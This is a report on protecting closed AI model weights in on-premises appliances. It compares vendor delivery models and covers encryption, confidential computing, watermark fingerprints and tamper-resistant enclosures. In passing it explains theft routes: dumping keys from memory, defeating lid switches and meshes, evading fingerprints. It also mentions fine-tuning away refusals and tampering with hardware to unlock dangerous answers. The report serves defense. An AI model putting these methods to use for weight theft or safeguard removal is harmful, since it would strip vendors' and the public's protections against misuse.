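# Sealed appliances and hardware-locked delivery of closed AI models

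## What a sealed model appliance is and whom it guards against

A sealed model appliance is a server, or a rack of servers, that runs an AI model inside a customer's own building. The customer can query the model, but the vendor has designed the machine so that the customer cannot copy the model itself.

A defense ministry might keep a vendor-supplied rack in a locked room of its data center. When an analyst upstairs types a question, it travels over the ministry's internal network to the rack, which computes an answer and sends it back the same way. The rack is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to the vendor or the public internet. Singapore has come close to this arrangement. CSIT (2023), an agency in the country's Ministry of Defence, announced a pilot of Google's isolated cloud system in November 2023. When Google made its Gemini models generally available on such a system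 in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the agency among the early adopters. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, according to Sambi (2026), the company's vice president for the product.

These customers want the machine on their own premises because their data is not allowed to leave. In *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, Lagonsin (2026) names buyers in defense, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where sovereignty or security rules can prevent them from using the public cloud.

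In return, the vendor risks exposing the model's weights. A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training produces. To answer a question, the machine turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it and starts again. This process, called inference, reads the weights repeatedly but never changes them. Anyone who has a readable copy of the weights and the code to run them has the model. A closed model is one whose weights the vendor does not publish, and only closed models need a sealed appliance. RAND (2024), an American research organization, points out in its report on securing model weights that once a model is public, there is no value in guarding a particular copy of it.

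In software-only delivery, an alternative to the appliance, the vendor installs a closed model on machines that the customer owns and administers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its supercomputer Venado, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The vendor has the same concerns as with an appliance, but the weights are easier to steal because they are not enclosed in vendor-built hardware.

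### The weights and their size

Training a frontier model is expensive. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that cost and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of its layers. In 2024, inference cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and in an appliance it is hardly an obstacle, since the program that runs the model is on the same machine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a competitor could learn from a stolen model as well as run it.

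All of this fits in a pocket. A trillion parameters, the usual unit for counting weights, is a round figure for a large model. At 8 bits each they take up 8 trillion bits, which is a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. One solid-state drive holds that. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a copy takes 1,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 143 seconds, well under three minutes. Vendors store models at various precisions, and the sums change accordingly:

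| Bits per weight | File size for a trillion weights | Copy at 7 gigabytes a second | Transfer over a 1-gigabit network line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4 min 46 s | about 4 h 27 min |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2 min 23 s | about 2 h 13 min |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1 min 11 s | about 1 h 7 min |

Many drives cannot keep up their top speed for a whole terabyte, but even at 1 gigabyte a second the 8-bit file takes only about 17 minutes to copy.

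The last column matters because people often count the size of the weights as a protection. RAND assumes that frontier models are easier to monitor and harder to steal because they take up terabytes and are still growing. That is plausible in the vendor's own data center, where a remote thief has to send the file over a network connection that the vendor can meter and throttle. In the ministry, though, the thief is standing next to the machine and can carry the file out of the building.

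Once a plain weight file is stolen, the vendor cannot recall it or disable it, as a company can disable a stolen password by changing it. The file runs offline without anyone's permission and can be copied exactly. The vendor may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it points to press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A stolen copy loses commercial value as better models come out, but it remains useful for any harmful purpose it was already good enough for.

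This explains the interest in tying weights to particular machines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a range of ways to do it. In the mildest, the vendor encrypts the weights so that only approved hardware can decrypt them. In a stricter approach, the computation depends on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. In the most extreme, the manufacturer burns the weights permanently into the silicon, leaving no file to copy. The rest of this report mostly covers the mildest approach.

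### Why ordinary server security runs backwards here

Ordinary server security is designed for cases where the owner of the building and the owner of the secret are on the same side. A bank's data center has guards, cameras, badge readers and login records that protect the bank against outsiders and the occasional dishonest employee. When a vendor's rack is in a customer's building, the customer controls these protections, and the customer is the party the vendor has to worry about. The customer decides who can enter and can turn off the cameras. It supplies the electricity, so it chooses when the machine loses power and when it starts up again. It also controls the network, so an alarm inside the rack reaches the vendor only if the customer lets it through. In an air-gapped room, the rack has no outside connection for sending an alarm.

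The customer can also attack the machine for as long as it stays in the building, whereas a burglar in somebody else's data center has minutes, perhaps an hour. The customer's engineers need to succeed only once, and they can work at night, give up and try again next month, send a part to a laboratory, or practice on similar hardware bought on the open market.

The vendor also gives up most of the controls it has over people who use its models through the internet, where it can see their queries, close accounts that look abusive, or withdraw a model altogether. With an air-gapped rack, it has only the controls it built in before delivery and whatever its technicians can do on visits that the customer has to approve.

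Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, study a similar problem on rented cloud servers. They assume that a model provider controls the software while somebody else controls the hardware, and one of their attackers has physical access and can attach a probe to the server's internal connections. The cloud operator's position is roughly that of the ministry here. The comparison makes the appliance look slightly safer than it is, because a cloud company caught stealing from one client could lose many others, and a ministry has no such clients to lose. Jain and colleagues say their defense is meant to make theft more expensive, and they do not promise secrecy. Sealed appliances are best judged the same way, by how much a given customer would have to spend to get the weights out.

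### Three kinds of customer

That depends on who the customer is, and the word covers at least three quite different opponents.

The mildest case is an honest institution with one dishonest employee. The ministry doesn't want to steal anything, but a technician with a badge does, for money, out of a grudge, or because a foreign service has recruited him. The building's guards and cameras now help protect the model, because the institution wants to catch him. His colleagues may also ask what he is doing, and he probably has no laboratory, so he has to work quickly. If he finds a readable file, he can copy it in two and a half minutes, but a lock that takes an hour to defeat, or a seal that shows a break at the next morning's inspection, may well stop him.

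A seal offers little protection when the institution itself wants the weights, because its own staff inspect the seal. The institution could have ordinary motives. It might want to pay for one rack and run ten, or to keep the model if the vendor raises the price or leaves the market. The vendor therefore has to rely on the contract and on engineering that works without anyone's cooperation. The contract is some deterrent, since an institution caught copying the weights faces a lawsuit and will get no further models. But the vendor might never discover a copy running on a closed network.

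The hardest customer to guard against is one that a state can compel or infiltrate. A government can order a hospital or a telephone company to open the room that houses the appliance and keep quiet, or it can place its own people on the staff. Even if the institution is honest, its promises do not bind the state. A state can also bring equipment and specialists that few companies have. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, that current hardware protections were not designed for sustained attack by such opponents. RAND had already observed that discussions of commercial security often omit high-priority state operations.

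At the ministry, the second and third customers are the same, because the institution that might want the weights is part of the state. At Los Alamos, the vendor and the customer answer to the same government, so the more likely threat is a foreign intelligence service with an insider. This is closer to the first case, but the attacker is far better equipped. Calling an appliance secure therefore means little unless the vendor specifies which of these customers it guards against.

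### Three things the customer might be after

Copying the weights reasonably gets the most attention because it makes the other kinds of misuse possible too. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model anywhere and retrain it freely. But a customer can also do the vendor real damage without reading the weights.

A customer can misuse a sealed appliance by running the model outside the license: for more users than the customer paid for, after the contract has expired, for a purpose the contract forbids, or on behalf of someone who could not have bought it. None of this requires breaking any encryption. A customer might clone the encrypted drives and try to start them in a second machine, which works if nothing ties the drives to the first machine. An expiry date is weak protection if the customer can set the clock, and an air-gapped machine cannot check the time with the vendor. *Re-Key-Free,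 Risky-Free* (2025) addresses the risk that a working copy of a model can leave the protected hardware once the model runs on infrastructure the customer manages. It proposes a lock inside the model itself, so that without the right key the model's accuracy falls to nearly that of random guessing. Such a lock would complement the hardware, but someone would still have to decide who holds the key.

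The other aim is to remove the safeguards. Vendors train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, and much of that training is stored in the weights. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which a fairly small number of further training examples removed these refusals without reducing the model's abilities. They distinguish this from tricking a model with a clever prompt, which occasionally gets a harmful answer but does not produce a permanently unrestricted model that the thief can pass on. Other safeguards are outside the weights, in filters that screen questions and answers and in logs of who asked what. In an appliance, these also run in the customer's building.

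Keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect the model's behavior, because a customer can change it by switching off a filter or overwriting some of the weights without reading them. Tampering with the hardware may be enough to do the same. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports research to that effect on the hardware that runs major models. The vendor therefore also needs the machine to reject altered software and weights, which requires separate engineering from keeping the weights secret.

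### Stored, moving and in use

Weights need protection in three states, each requiring different defenses. The easiest to understand is storage, when the weights are on a drive. Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key, a short secret number, so a thief who takes only the drive can't use the weights. This reduces what must be guarded from a terabyte to a few dozen bytes. But the key still needs protection, and it must already be somewhere in the building if the air-gapped rack has to restart by itself after a power failure.

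Weights also move, first from the vendor to the site, over a network or by courier. *teun van der weij's shortform* quotes a press report describing an OpenAI representative who arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Such measures protect the weights from outsiders in transit, but not from the people who receive them. The weights then move again inside the machine, from the drive to main memory and on to the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Anyone who removes the cover can reach those connections, and Jain and colleagues describe the traffic between the main processor and the accelerators as unencrypted in common deployments.

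The third state is use, where encryption is limited in principle because the accelerator has to multiply by the actual weights, so they must be readable at some point inside the machine. The weights are in use for as long as the service runs. As Jain and colleagues explain, the software loads them into the accelerators' memory when the service starts, keeps them there, and reads them again for every step of every answer.

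The main protection is confidential computing, a set of processor features that isolate a running program, and usually encrypt its memory, against the machine's own administrator. Gekker and colleagues expect it to let vendors of closed models run them on hardware they do not own, including customers' own servers, while keeping control of the weights. The industry and government experts behind their agenda ranked it fourth in importance among all AI security priorities. How well it withstands a customer who can open the machine is much less settled. This matters because a thief will target whichever of the three states has the weakest protection. Strong encryption on the drives does little for the vendor if the weights can be read from the accelerators.

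## How closed models reach customer sites

A vendor that installs a closed model in a customer's building can keep control of it in two ways. It can supply the machine, so that the customer cannot handle the parts before the vendor assembles them. It can also keep a connection to the machine, which lets it check the software and stop it if necessary. Google sells its Gemini models in one form without the connection and in another on hardware it does not supply, so its products are useful for comparing the two methods. Some other vendors use neither.

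### Gemini on Google's own hardware

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud services that runs in the customer's data center, on anything from a single server to hundreds of racks. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run on it, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shirodkar also wrote that the air-gapped version was authorized for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. SiliconANGLE reported that Gemini was released on the air-gapped version that August, with a preview on the connected version.

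Google supplies the machines for air-gapped customers. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, an overview of the range, lists full data center racks and a ruggedized portable unit for remote locations. Both operate inside the customer's perimeter with no link to Google, so someone on site, not necessarily Google, has to run them. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* promise copies of the current software versions to customers who do not buy Google's own operation of the system.

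A customer who runs the system and receives copies of its software has many more ways to try to extract the weights than a user who only types questions. Google relies on confidential computing to prevent this. It names two forms in its availability announcement, Intel's for the main processors and Nvidia's for the accelerators.

Most of what the companies publish about this protection concerns the customer's data. Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, promises at some length that nobody can view or alter a customer's prompts, then adds that model owners can also guard against unauthorized access or tampering. This emphasis is natural in a sales document, since buyers care about their own secrets first, but it leaves the claims about the weights brief and imprecise. Dell, which makes servers for the connected version, claims that models and data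 stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of accelerator.) That claim covers the route between the two memories but leaves open whether someone who reached the GPU memory could read what it holds.

### Gemini on the customer's hardware

The connected version begins with a shopping list. The customer orders a Dell PowerEdge XE9680 server directly from Dell, in the exact configuration that Google has certified, with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators and 2 terabytes of main memory. It weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* gives the whole parts list, down to the power cords, and then the procedure:

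1. The customer installs the server, starts it under an ordinary copy of Linux and runs a Google test program with full administrator rights.
2. It sends Google the results, along with the server's service tag and the identifiers of its data drives.
3. A Google technician visits and replaces the customer's Linux with Google's software.

From then on, Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers protected by confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists model weights and prompts as what these machines protect while in use.

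Google keeps control by requiring the server to prove repeatedly, over the internet, that it is running the approved software. This proof, called remote attestation, relies on a statement that the processor signs. Google Cloud's *How it works* describes the repeated exchange as a heartbeat between the server and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

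Copying a terabyte takes two and a half minutes, so a cut-off after half an hour would not stop a customer who had already found a way to read the weights. The heartbeat is much better at enforcing the license. If a customer stops paying, Google can refuse to renew its approval and the model stops working within the hour, which is not possible with an air-gapped rack.

The firewall settings that Google requires show that the connection is also used for management traffic, model downloads and a "recitation check service", which, judging by its name, tests whether the model is repeating text it memorized in training. If that check runs on Google's side, the customer cannot disable this safeguard by tampering with the server. The server also takes its time from Google's clocks, which makes it harder to keep using an expired license by setting the date back, though the time signals still cross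 the customer's network.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the customer received the server from Dell first and could have kept it for weeks before the technician arrived. The test program requires the password to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can control the server even when its main system is off, so the customer evidently holds that password at that stage. As defenses, Google's parts list includes a Trusted Platform Module, which releases a key only if the machine started with approved software, and drives that encrypt their own contents. But the server is a commercial Dell model, and the list contains no special enclosure.

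One service on the list, Dell's Keep Your Hard Drive, lets customers keep failed drives instead of returning them. A hospital or a bank wants this because its records might be on the drive. The service works against Google if the drive also holds Gemini's weights, because the customer then keeps those too, and only encryption protects them.

The available model is also modest. Google's August 2025 announcement listed both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger 2.5 Pro for the platform as a whole, but in mid-2026 the documentation for the connected version still listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash. That documentation may have been out of date, because Sambi had announced in April 2026 that the latest Flash models were in preview for connected customers on Nvidia's newer Blackwell servers. Google Cloud's terms, published with the ordering instructions, allowed the preview only for testing, not production,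 and only in fifteen countries.

Still, the pattern suits Google, because the machine that the customer has handled most gets the smaller and cheaper family of models, and Google would lose less if those were stolen. Google has not given this as a reason, and speed or price could explain the pattern equally well. The range also has a third form, which installs Google's management software on servers the customer already owns. The overview page advertises third-party language models for this form and does not mention Gemini.

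### An appliance from a reseller

Cirrascale, a small cloud company in San Diego, sells Gemini on a similar Dell server with eight Nvidia accelerators and has made the boldest public claims about how the model is protected. It announced the service in April 2026 (Cirrascale, 2026). Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine, not Google (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026).

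According to Driggers, the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone violates the confidential computing protections, the machine shuts down and records a marker, and must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gives the same account, also based on Cirrascale's statements.

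Taken literally, the claim about memory is hard to reconcile with an appliance that has no connection, because a server that loses power has to get the model back from somewhere. A connected server could download it again, though a terabyte would take over two hours at 1 gigabit a second, the minimum speed Google requires for its own connected version. A disconnected server would have to wait for a courier to bring a copy after every power cut, which banks would be unlikely to accept.

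The certified Dell configuration also has six large drives, about 92 terabytes in all, for the data of the virtual machines that serve Gemini. Most likely, an encrypted copy of the model stays on the drives and the readable copy exists only in memory. That would be a sensible design, and it would make Driggers's statement true of the readable copy. But the encrypted copy would remain in the building after the power is cut, and its security would depend on who can obtain the key.

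The hardware limits how large the model inside could be. Eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each provide 1,128 gigabytes in total. To answer quickly, a model must keep all its parameters in that memory, along with working data for each conversation. At 8 bits per parameter, that leaves room for about a trillion parameters at most.

It is also unclear whether the appliance can run without a connection. VentureBeat describes it as fully disconnected, and Driggers says it needs to connect to Google only to load a new model. Customers who cannot allow even that get a replacement server with the new version installed, and Cirrascale purges the old one. However, Google's documentation for Gemini on customer-owned Dell servers requires an uninterrupted connection, and Sambi describes the air-gapped version as running on hardware that Google supplies. Perhaps Google has approved an air-gapped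 version on Dell machines for this partner. A buyer would want that in writing, because a server that shuts down after 30 minutes offline is useless in a sealed room, and Google cannot stop a server that never reports to it.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps more control than Google does in either form. In December 2025 it launched AI Factories, which offer Nvidia accelerators and its own Trainium chips inside the customer's data center (AWS, 2025). The customer provides the floor space, electricity and network connectivity. AWS deploys and fully manages the equipment, and reserves each installation for one customer or for a community the customer designates.

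The service includes Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS resells access to models from many developers, so customers do not have to negotiate with each one. If a developer's closed model runs in such an installation, its weights are in the customer's building, on machines that AWS administers. The developer controls neither the building nor the machines, so it has to trust AWS as much as any lock to keep the customer from getting at the weights. That trust may be reasonable, since AWS would lose a great deal of business if developers stopped supplying it. In its launch press release, AWS stresses data sovereignty and speed of deployment but does not discuss the protection of weights.

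Microsoft sells disconnected versions of Azure, its cloud platform, for customers' own sites, but accounts differ on whether they include OpenAI's closed models. When Google announced its plans in 2025, TechTarget reported that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service had no on-premises version. A year later, when VentureBeat asked Driggers about Microsoft's on-premises deployments with OpenAI models, he said they were quite different from his own product, in which the actual model leaves the vendor's cloud. Driggers was selling a competing product, so his answer is weak evidence about Microsoft. But the distinction he drew matters for any "on-premises AI" product, because if a local server only forwards questions to a distant data center, the weights are not on site and cannot be stolen from there.

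### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The weights of an OpenAI model are certainly on site at Los Alamos. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* names Microsoft as a partner and says that researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine.

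The briefcases of model weights arrived under armed escort in May 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model runs on Venado, a supercomputer that HPE Cray and Nvidia built for the laboratory, rather than on a vendor's sealed appliance. Venado has some 3,480 of Nvidia's combined processor and accelerator chips in dozens of eight-foot-tall cabinets. It served a wide range of research at first, but in August it moved to a classified network for weapons work, which cut off several of the scientific projects already using it. Scientists query the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone uses a chatbot.

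After the handover, the model was on a government machine that OpenAI had not built. Published accounts of the deployment describe no technical barrier between the laboratory's administrators and the weights, but neither side has much reason to publicize one, so it may exist. The arrangement makes sense even without a barrier, because OpenAI benefits from the laboratory's existing security. A nuclear weapons laboratory already searches, vets and watches its own people, and its rules against carrying data off a classified system cover model weights as well as bomb designs.

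OpenAI gets very little protection against the government itself. If the two disagreed over how the laboratory used the model, OpenAI could refuse to deliver the next one, but it could not remotely switch off the one it had already delivered. OpenAI has arranged a different kind of control elsewhere. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI's own security-cleared engineers will help the government with a classified deployment, with cleared safety researchers also involved. Staff on site can notice misuse that a machine without a connection cannot report, but only for as long as the customer lets them in.

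### Models delivered as software

Los Alamos is a single customer with armed guards, whereas Cohere and Mistral sell closed models as software to ordinary companies. Cohere, based in Toronto, offers private deployments on a customer's own servers, including for its workplace assistant, North. Mistral, a French company, licenses its commercial models for customers to deploy themselves. The customer chooses and owns the hardware and can disconnect it from the internet, and its staff have administrator rights. This arrangement attracts many buyers because they can use accelerators they already have and nobody from the vendor has to visit.

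If a vendor sends a model as an encrypted file with a program that unlocks it for licensed customers, someone with administrator rights on the machine can still extract the weights. To run the model, the program has to load the key and decrypt the weights into memory. An administrator controls the machine, so he can pause the program and copy its memory, including the key. He can also alter the program to write the decrypted weights to a drive or skip the license check. These attacks take skill, but they don't require a laboratory or leave marks on the casing.

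Encrypting the model file gives some protection against an employee who copies it off a shared drive, but very little against the people who run the server. Confidential computing would change this by preventing administrators from accessing the running program. If a Cohere or Mistral customer runs the model on ordinary servers without confidential computing, the vendor's only protection is the contract and the customer's good faith, whatever format the file is in.

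Some of these models need less protection because the vendor has published their weights. Cohere has released the weights of several of its Command models under licenses that prohibit commercial use, and Mistral did the same with Large 2 in July 2024. Google's platform also runs Gemma, a family of Google models with public weights.

A vendor might still lock down a published model at a customer's site to protect revenue. The lock could stop a customer from running ten copies after paying for one, or from using the model commercially without a license, but it could not keep the model secret from a competitor or a foreign government. However, vendors often adapt a published model for a particular customer, and the adapted weights can be as secret as those of any closed model.

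### The Miqu leak

Mistral has already lost a model this way. In late January 2024 an unfamiliar 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link to it spread on the forum 4chan. It was the strongest downloadable model in most tests, and in one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users noticed that it resembled Mistral's closed models. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company tended to release models without fanfare, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

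In a January 31 post quoted by TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70B and Mistral 70B* (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". He wrote that Mistral had hurriedly retrained the model from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, to start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that its weights were stored at lower precision to make the file smaller.

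The leak came from the mildest of the three kinds of customer, an institution with one employee who broke the rules and may not have meant any harm. At 4 bits a weight, a model of this size takes up 35 gigabytes, which a drive reading 1 gigabyte a second can copy in 35 seconds. Strangers then ran the file on their own computers without needing anything from Mistral, so the employee either received a readable file or could make one without much trouble. The phrase "quite openly" suggests that he received one.

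In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, users debated whether the site should remove the leaked files. One said that Mistral did not seem to care and that the leak could not be undone anyway. Mensch's post was relaxed, which makes sense because Mistral had a better model on the way. A leak would have been more damaging to a vendor if it had exposed its current best model.

### Tracing a leaked copy

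Mensch knew that the leak came from a customer's employee. He did not say how he knew, though the watermark may have been the reason. A watermark can trace a leak to a customer if the vendor gives each customer a slightly different copy of the model, known as a fingerprinted copy.

One method hides the fingerprint in the weights themselves. For each customer, the vendor draws a long secret sequence of plus and minus signs, one for each weight it wants to mark. It then shifts each of these weights by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign. The changes are far too small to affect the model's answers. When a leaked copy turns up, the vendor subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the sign in a given customer's sequence, and takes the average:

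average of (leaked weight − original weight) × sign

The average is about ε for the customer whose copy leaked, because every shift agrees with its sign. For any other customer, the agreements and disagreements cancel, so the average is close to zero.

Compression and further training also change the weights, often by much more than ε, but these changes are unrelated to the secret signs, so they mostly cancel too. If their typical size is σ, they add noise of about σ/√n to the average, where n is the number of marked weights. For example, if there are a billion marked weights and the thief's changes are a thousand times larger than the mark, the fingerprint is about 32 times larger than the noise (√1,000,000,000 ≈ 31,600, divided by 1,000), which is far too large to be due to chance.

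Rounding the weights to 4 bits erases the faint mark from most of them. But a few weights lie so close to the boundary between two rounded values that the mark pushes them across it, in the direction of the secret sign. With a billion weights, there are enough of these to preserve the average.

The sum assumes that the thief leaves the weights in order and does not know the signs. The parts of a neural network can be reordered without changing its answers, so a careful thief could shuffle them, and the vendor would have to work out the original order before comparing the weights. If two customers averaged their copies, each fingerprint would be half as strong, but at this strength it would still identify both customers. A thief could also use the stolen model's answers to train a new model, which would have different weights and no fingerprint.

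The other common method works when the vendor can query a suspect model but cannot see its weights. Before delivery, the vendor trains each customer's copy to give peculiar replies to a handful of nonsense questions that nobody would ask by accident. Later it asks the suspect model the same questions. Retraining may remove some of these replies, so the vendor plants a number of them. If each of 20 had a 70 percent chance of disappearing, and the losses were independent, all of them would disappear in only about one in 1,250 cases. The losses are probably not independent, because training that removes one odd reply tends to weaken similar ones, and a thief who suspects a fingerprint can train the model with that aim. How well the method survives depends on how hard the thief tries, which this calculation cannot account for.

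Either kind of fingerprint identifies only the customer, who must then find the employee responsible. This is a good deterrent for a company with careless or disloyal staff, because it gives management its own reason to guard the file. It does not help against a ministry that runs a stolen copy on a closed network, because the vendor never gets to examine that copy. Connected servers download their models from Google, so Google could easily give each server a uniquely marked copy, but its installation documents do not mention marking the models.

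### The deliveries compared

The table runs roughly from most to least vendor control. "Not stated" means the vendor's announcement or the published accounts do not settle the point. Microsoft is absent because accounts conflict on what it delivers.

| Delivery | Hardware | Administrator | Connection to the vendor | What is said to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Factories | AWS installs it in the customer's space | AWS | Over the customer's network; whether it can run isolated is not stated | Not stated |
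| Gemini, air-gapped | Google supplies it | Google or another operator, depending on the contract | None | Intel and Nvidia confidential computing |
| Gemini, connected | The customer buys a certified Dell server | Google for the software, the customer for the hardware | Constant; the model stops after 30 minutes without it | Confidential virtual machines and remote attestation |
| Gemini from Cirrascale | Cirrascale or the customer owns a Dell server | Division of rights not stated | Only for new models, according to Cirrascale | Readable model in memory only; shutdown on intrusion |
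| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory's supercomputer | The laboratory | None | Armed escort on the way; not stated after installation |
| Cohere and Mistral software | The customer's own servers | The customer | The customer can cut it | Contract and license; a watermark in the leaked Mistral copy |

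## Locked racks, seals and tamper sensors

To attack a server physically, a customer usually has to open its case or make a hole in it. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, divide the defenses into three kinds. Tamper evidence is a seal or mark that shows an examiner whether someone has been inside. Tamper resistance uses locks, metal barriers, unusual screws or hard resin to make it harder to get in. Tamper response uses sensors to detect an intrusion and a circuit to react to it, usually by erasing secrets.

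"Tamper-proof" is a stronger claim than "tamper-resistant". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reserves the term for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat, so a box that is tamper-proof against a hospital could be only tamper-resistant against an intelligence service.

### Seals, locks and lid switches

The cheapest protection is a sticker across the seam of the case, with an adhesive that reacts to peeling, solvents and extreme temperatures. Drimer and colleagues warn that it is hard to make a seal that isn't trivial to bypass, and that seals provide very little protection if the people who check them are untrained.

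Nuclear inspectors use seals that are hard to forge. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) describes International Atomic Energy Agency seals with random features, such as scratches in metal, blobs of solder or irregularly cut optical fibers. Inspectors record the pattern when they attach the seal, and a laboratory later compares the returned seal with the record. A forger would have to reproduce the random pattern exactly. A model vendor could get some of the same benefit by painting glitter nail polish over the screws and taking a clear photograph of the pattern.

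The same material can count as tamper resistance or tamper evidence, depending on whether anyone can inspect it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the documentation for a commercial key-storage device, counts the epoxy around the electronics only as resistance. The epoxy would also show signs of tampering, but nobody can inspect it inside the sealed case.

Locks provide less protection than they appear to. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture by David Boak, of the US National Security Agency, who said that an expert using force could open even the best safes in several minutes. Steel has not become much harder since, and a customer that owns the room has more time than that.

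The simplest tamper response is a switch under the lid. Amazon's module for guarding its cloud customers' keys has a hard metal enclosure and a switch that erases the secrets inside if the cover is removed, according to documentation quoted in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a proposal for protecting whole computers. Such a switch detects only the removal of the lid, so an intruder can drill through the side, glue the switch down and then open the lid without setting off the alarm.

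### Meshes and memory that erases itself

To detect drilling, manufacturers wrap the electronics in a mesh, a thin foil with a long electrical trace that winds back and forth over the whole surface. A circuit inside continuously measures the trace. The current stops if a drill cuts the trace, and the resistance drops if a metal tool connects two neighboring loops. An attacker can try to drill between the loops, or expose part of the trace and solder a bypass around the spot he wants to cut. Both are harder if the trace is finer and its loops are closer together, so manufacturers put much of their effort into making very fine traces.

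The alarm normally erases a key of a few dozen bytes, which makes the encrypted weights on the drives useless. The key is in a small memory chip that loses its contents without power, and a battery keeps the chip and the sensors running if the customer unplugs the device. When the alarm goes off, the circuit cuts the chip's power or, better, overwrites the key. Drimer and colleagues explain that cutting the power may not be enough, because memory can keep its contents for seconds or even minutes at extreme temperatures, and data that stays in the same cells for a long time can leave an imprint. An attacker might therefore chill the device before breaking in, so strong enclosures include a temperature sensor.

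In an AI server, the alarm also has to trigger the erasure of the readable weights in the accelerators' memory. An Nvidia H200 can write to its own memory at about 4.8 terabytes a second, so it could overwrite all 141 gigabytes in about 30 milliseconds, but only if the alarm reached it while it was still running.

An enclosure can also work without a battery if a circuit calculates a secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh in its wall. No two meshes have exactly the same properties, and drilling through the wall changes them, so the circuit can no longer calculate the key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the calculation may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop someone who breaks in while the machine is running. They suggest adding active sensors, which respond in milliseconds.

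### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, including hardware security modules (HSMs), which store keys and use them without revealing them. Its physical requirements have four levels, which AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarizes:

| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
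| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure, individually identifiable seals, openings that resist probing, and sensors on removable covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of unprotected secrets. The device must also cope with abnormal operating conditions or pass tests of them |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, with built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

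If a customer might drill into the device, the most important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 device needs sensors only on its covers and doors, but a Level 4 device must also detect a hole in the back wall.

Only a few products reach Level 4, the highest rating. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. The Private Machines product is a complete server. NIST's *Certificate #3932*, issued under the older FIPS 140-2, describes a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets when someone physically tampers with it. The *Private Machines* page in the software company HashiCorp's partner directory says that unauthorized people cannot reach the data "even with physical access and even when compelled". This is a marketing claim, but it describes the protection a model vendor would want. A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was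 awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

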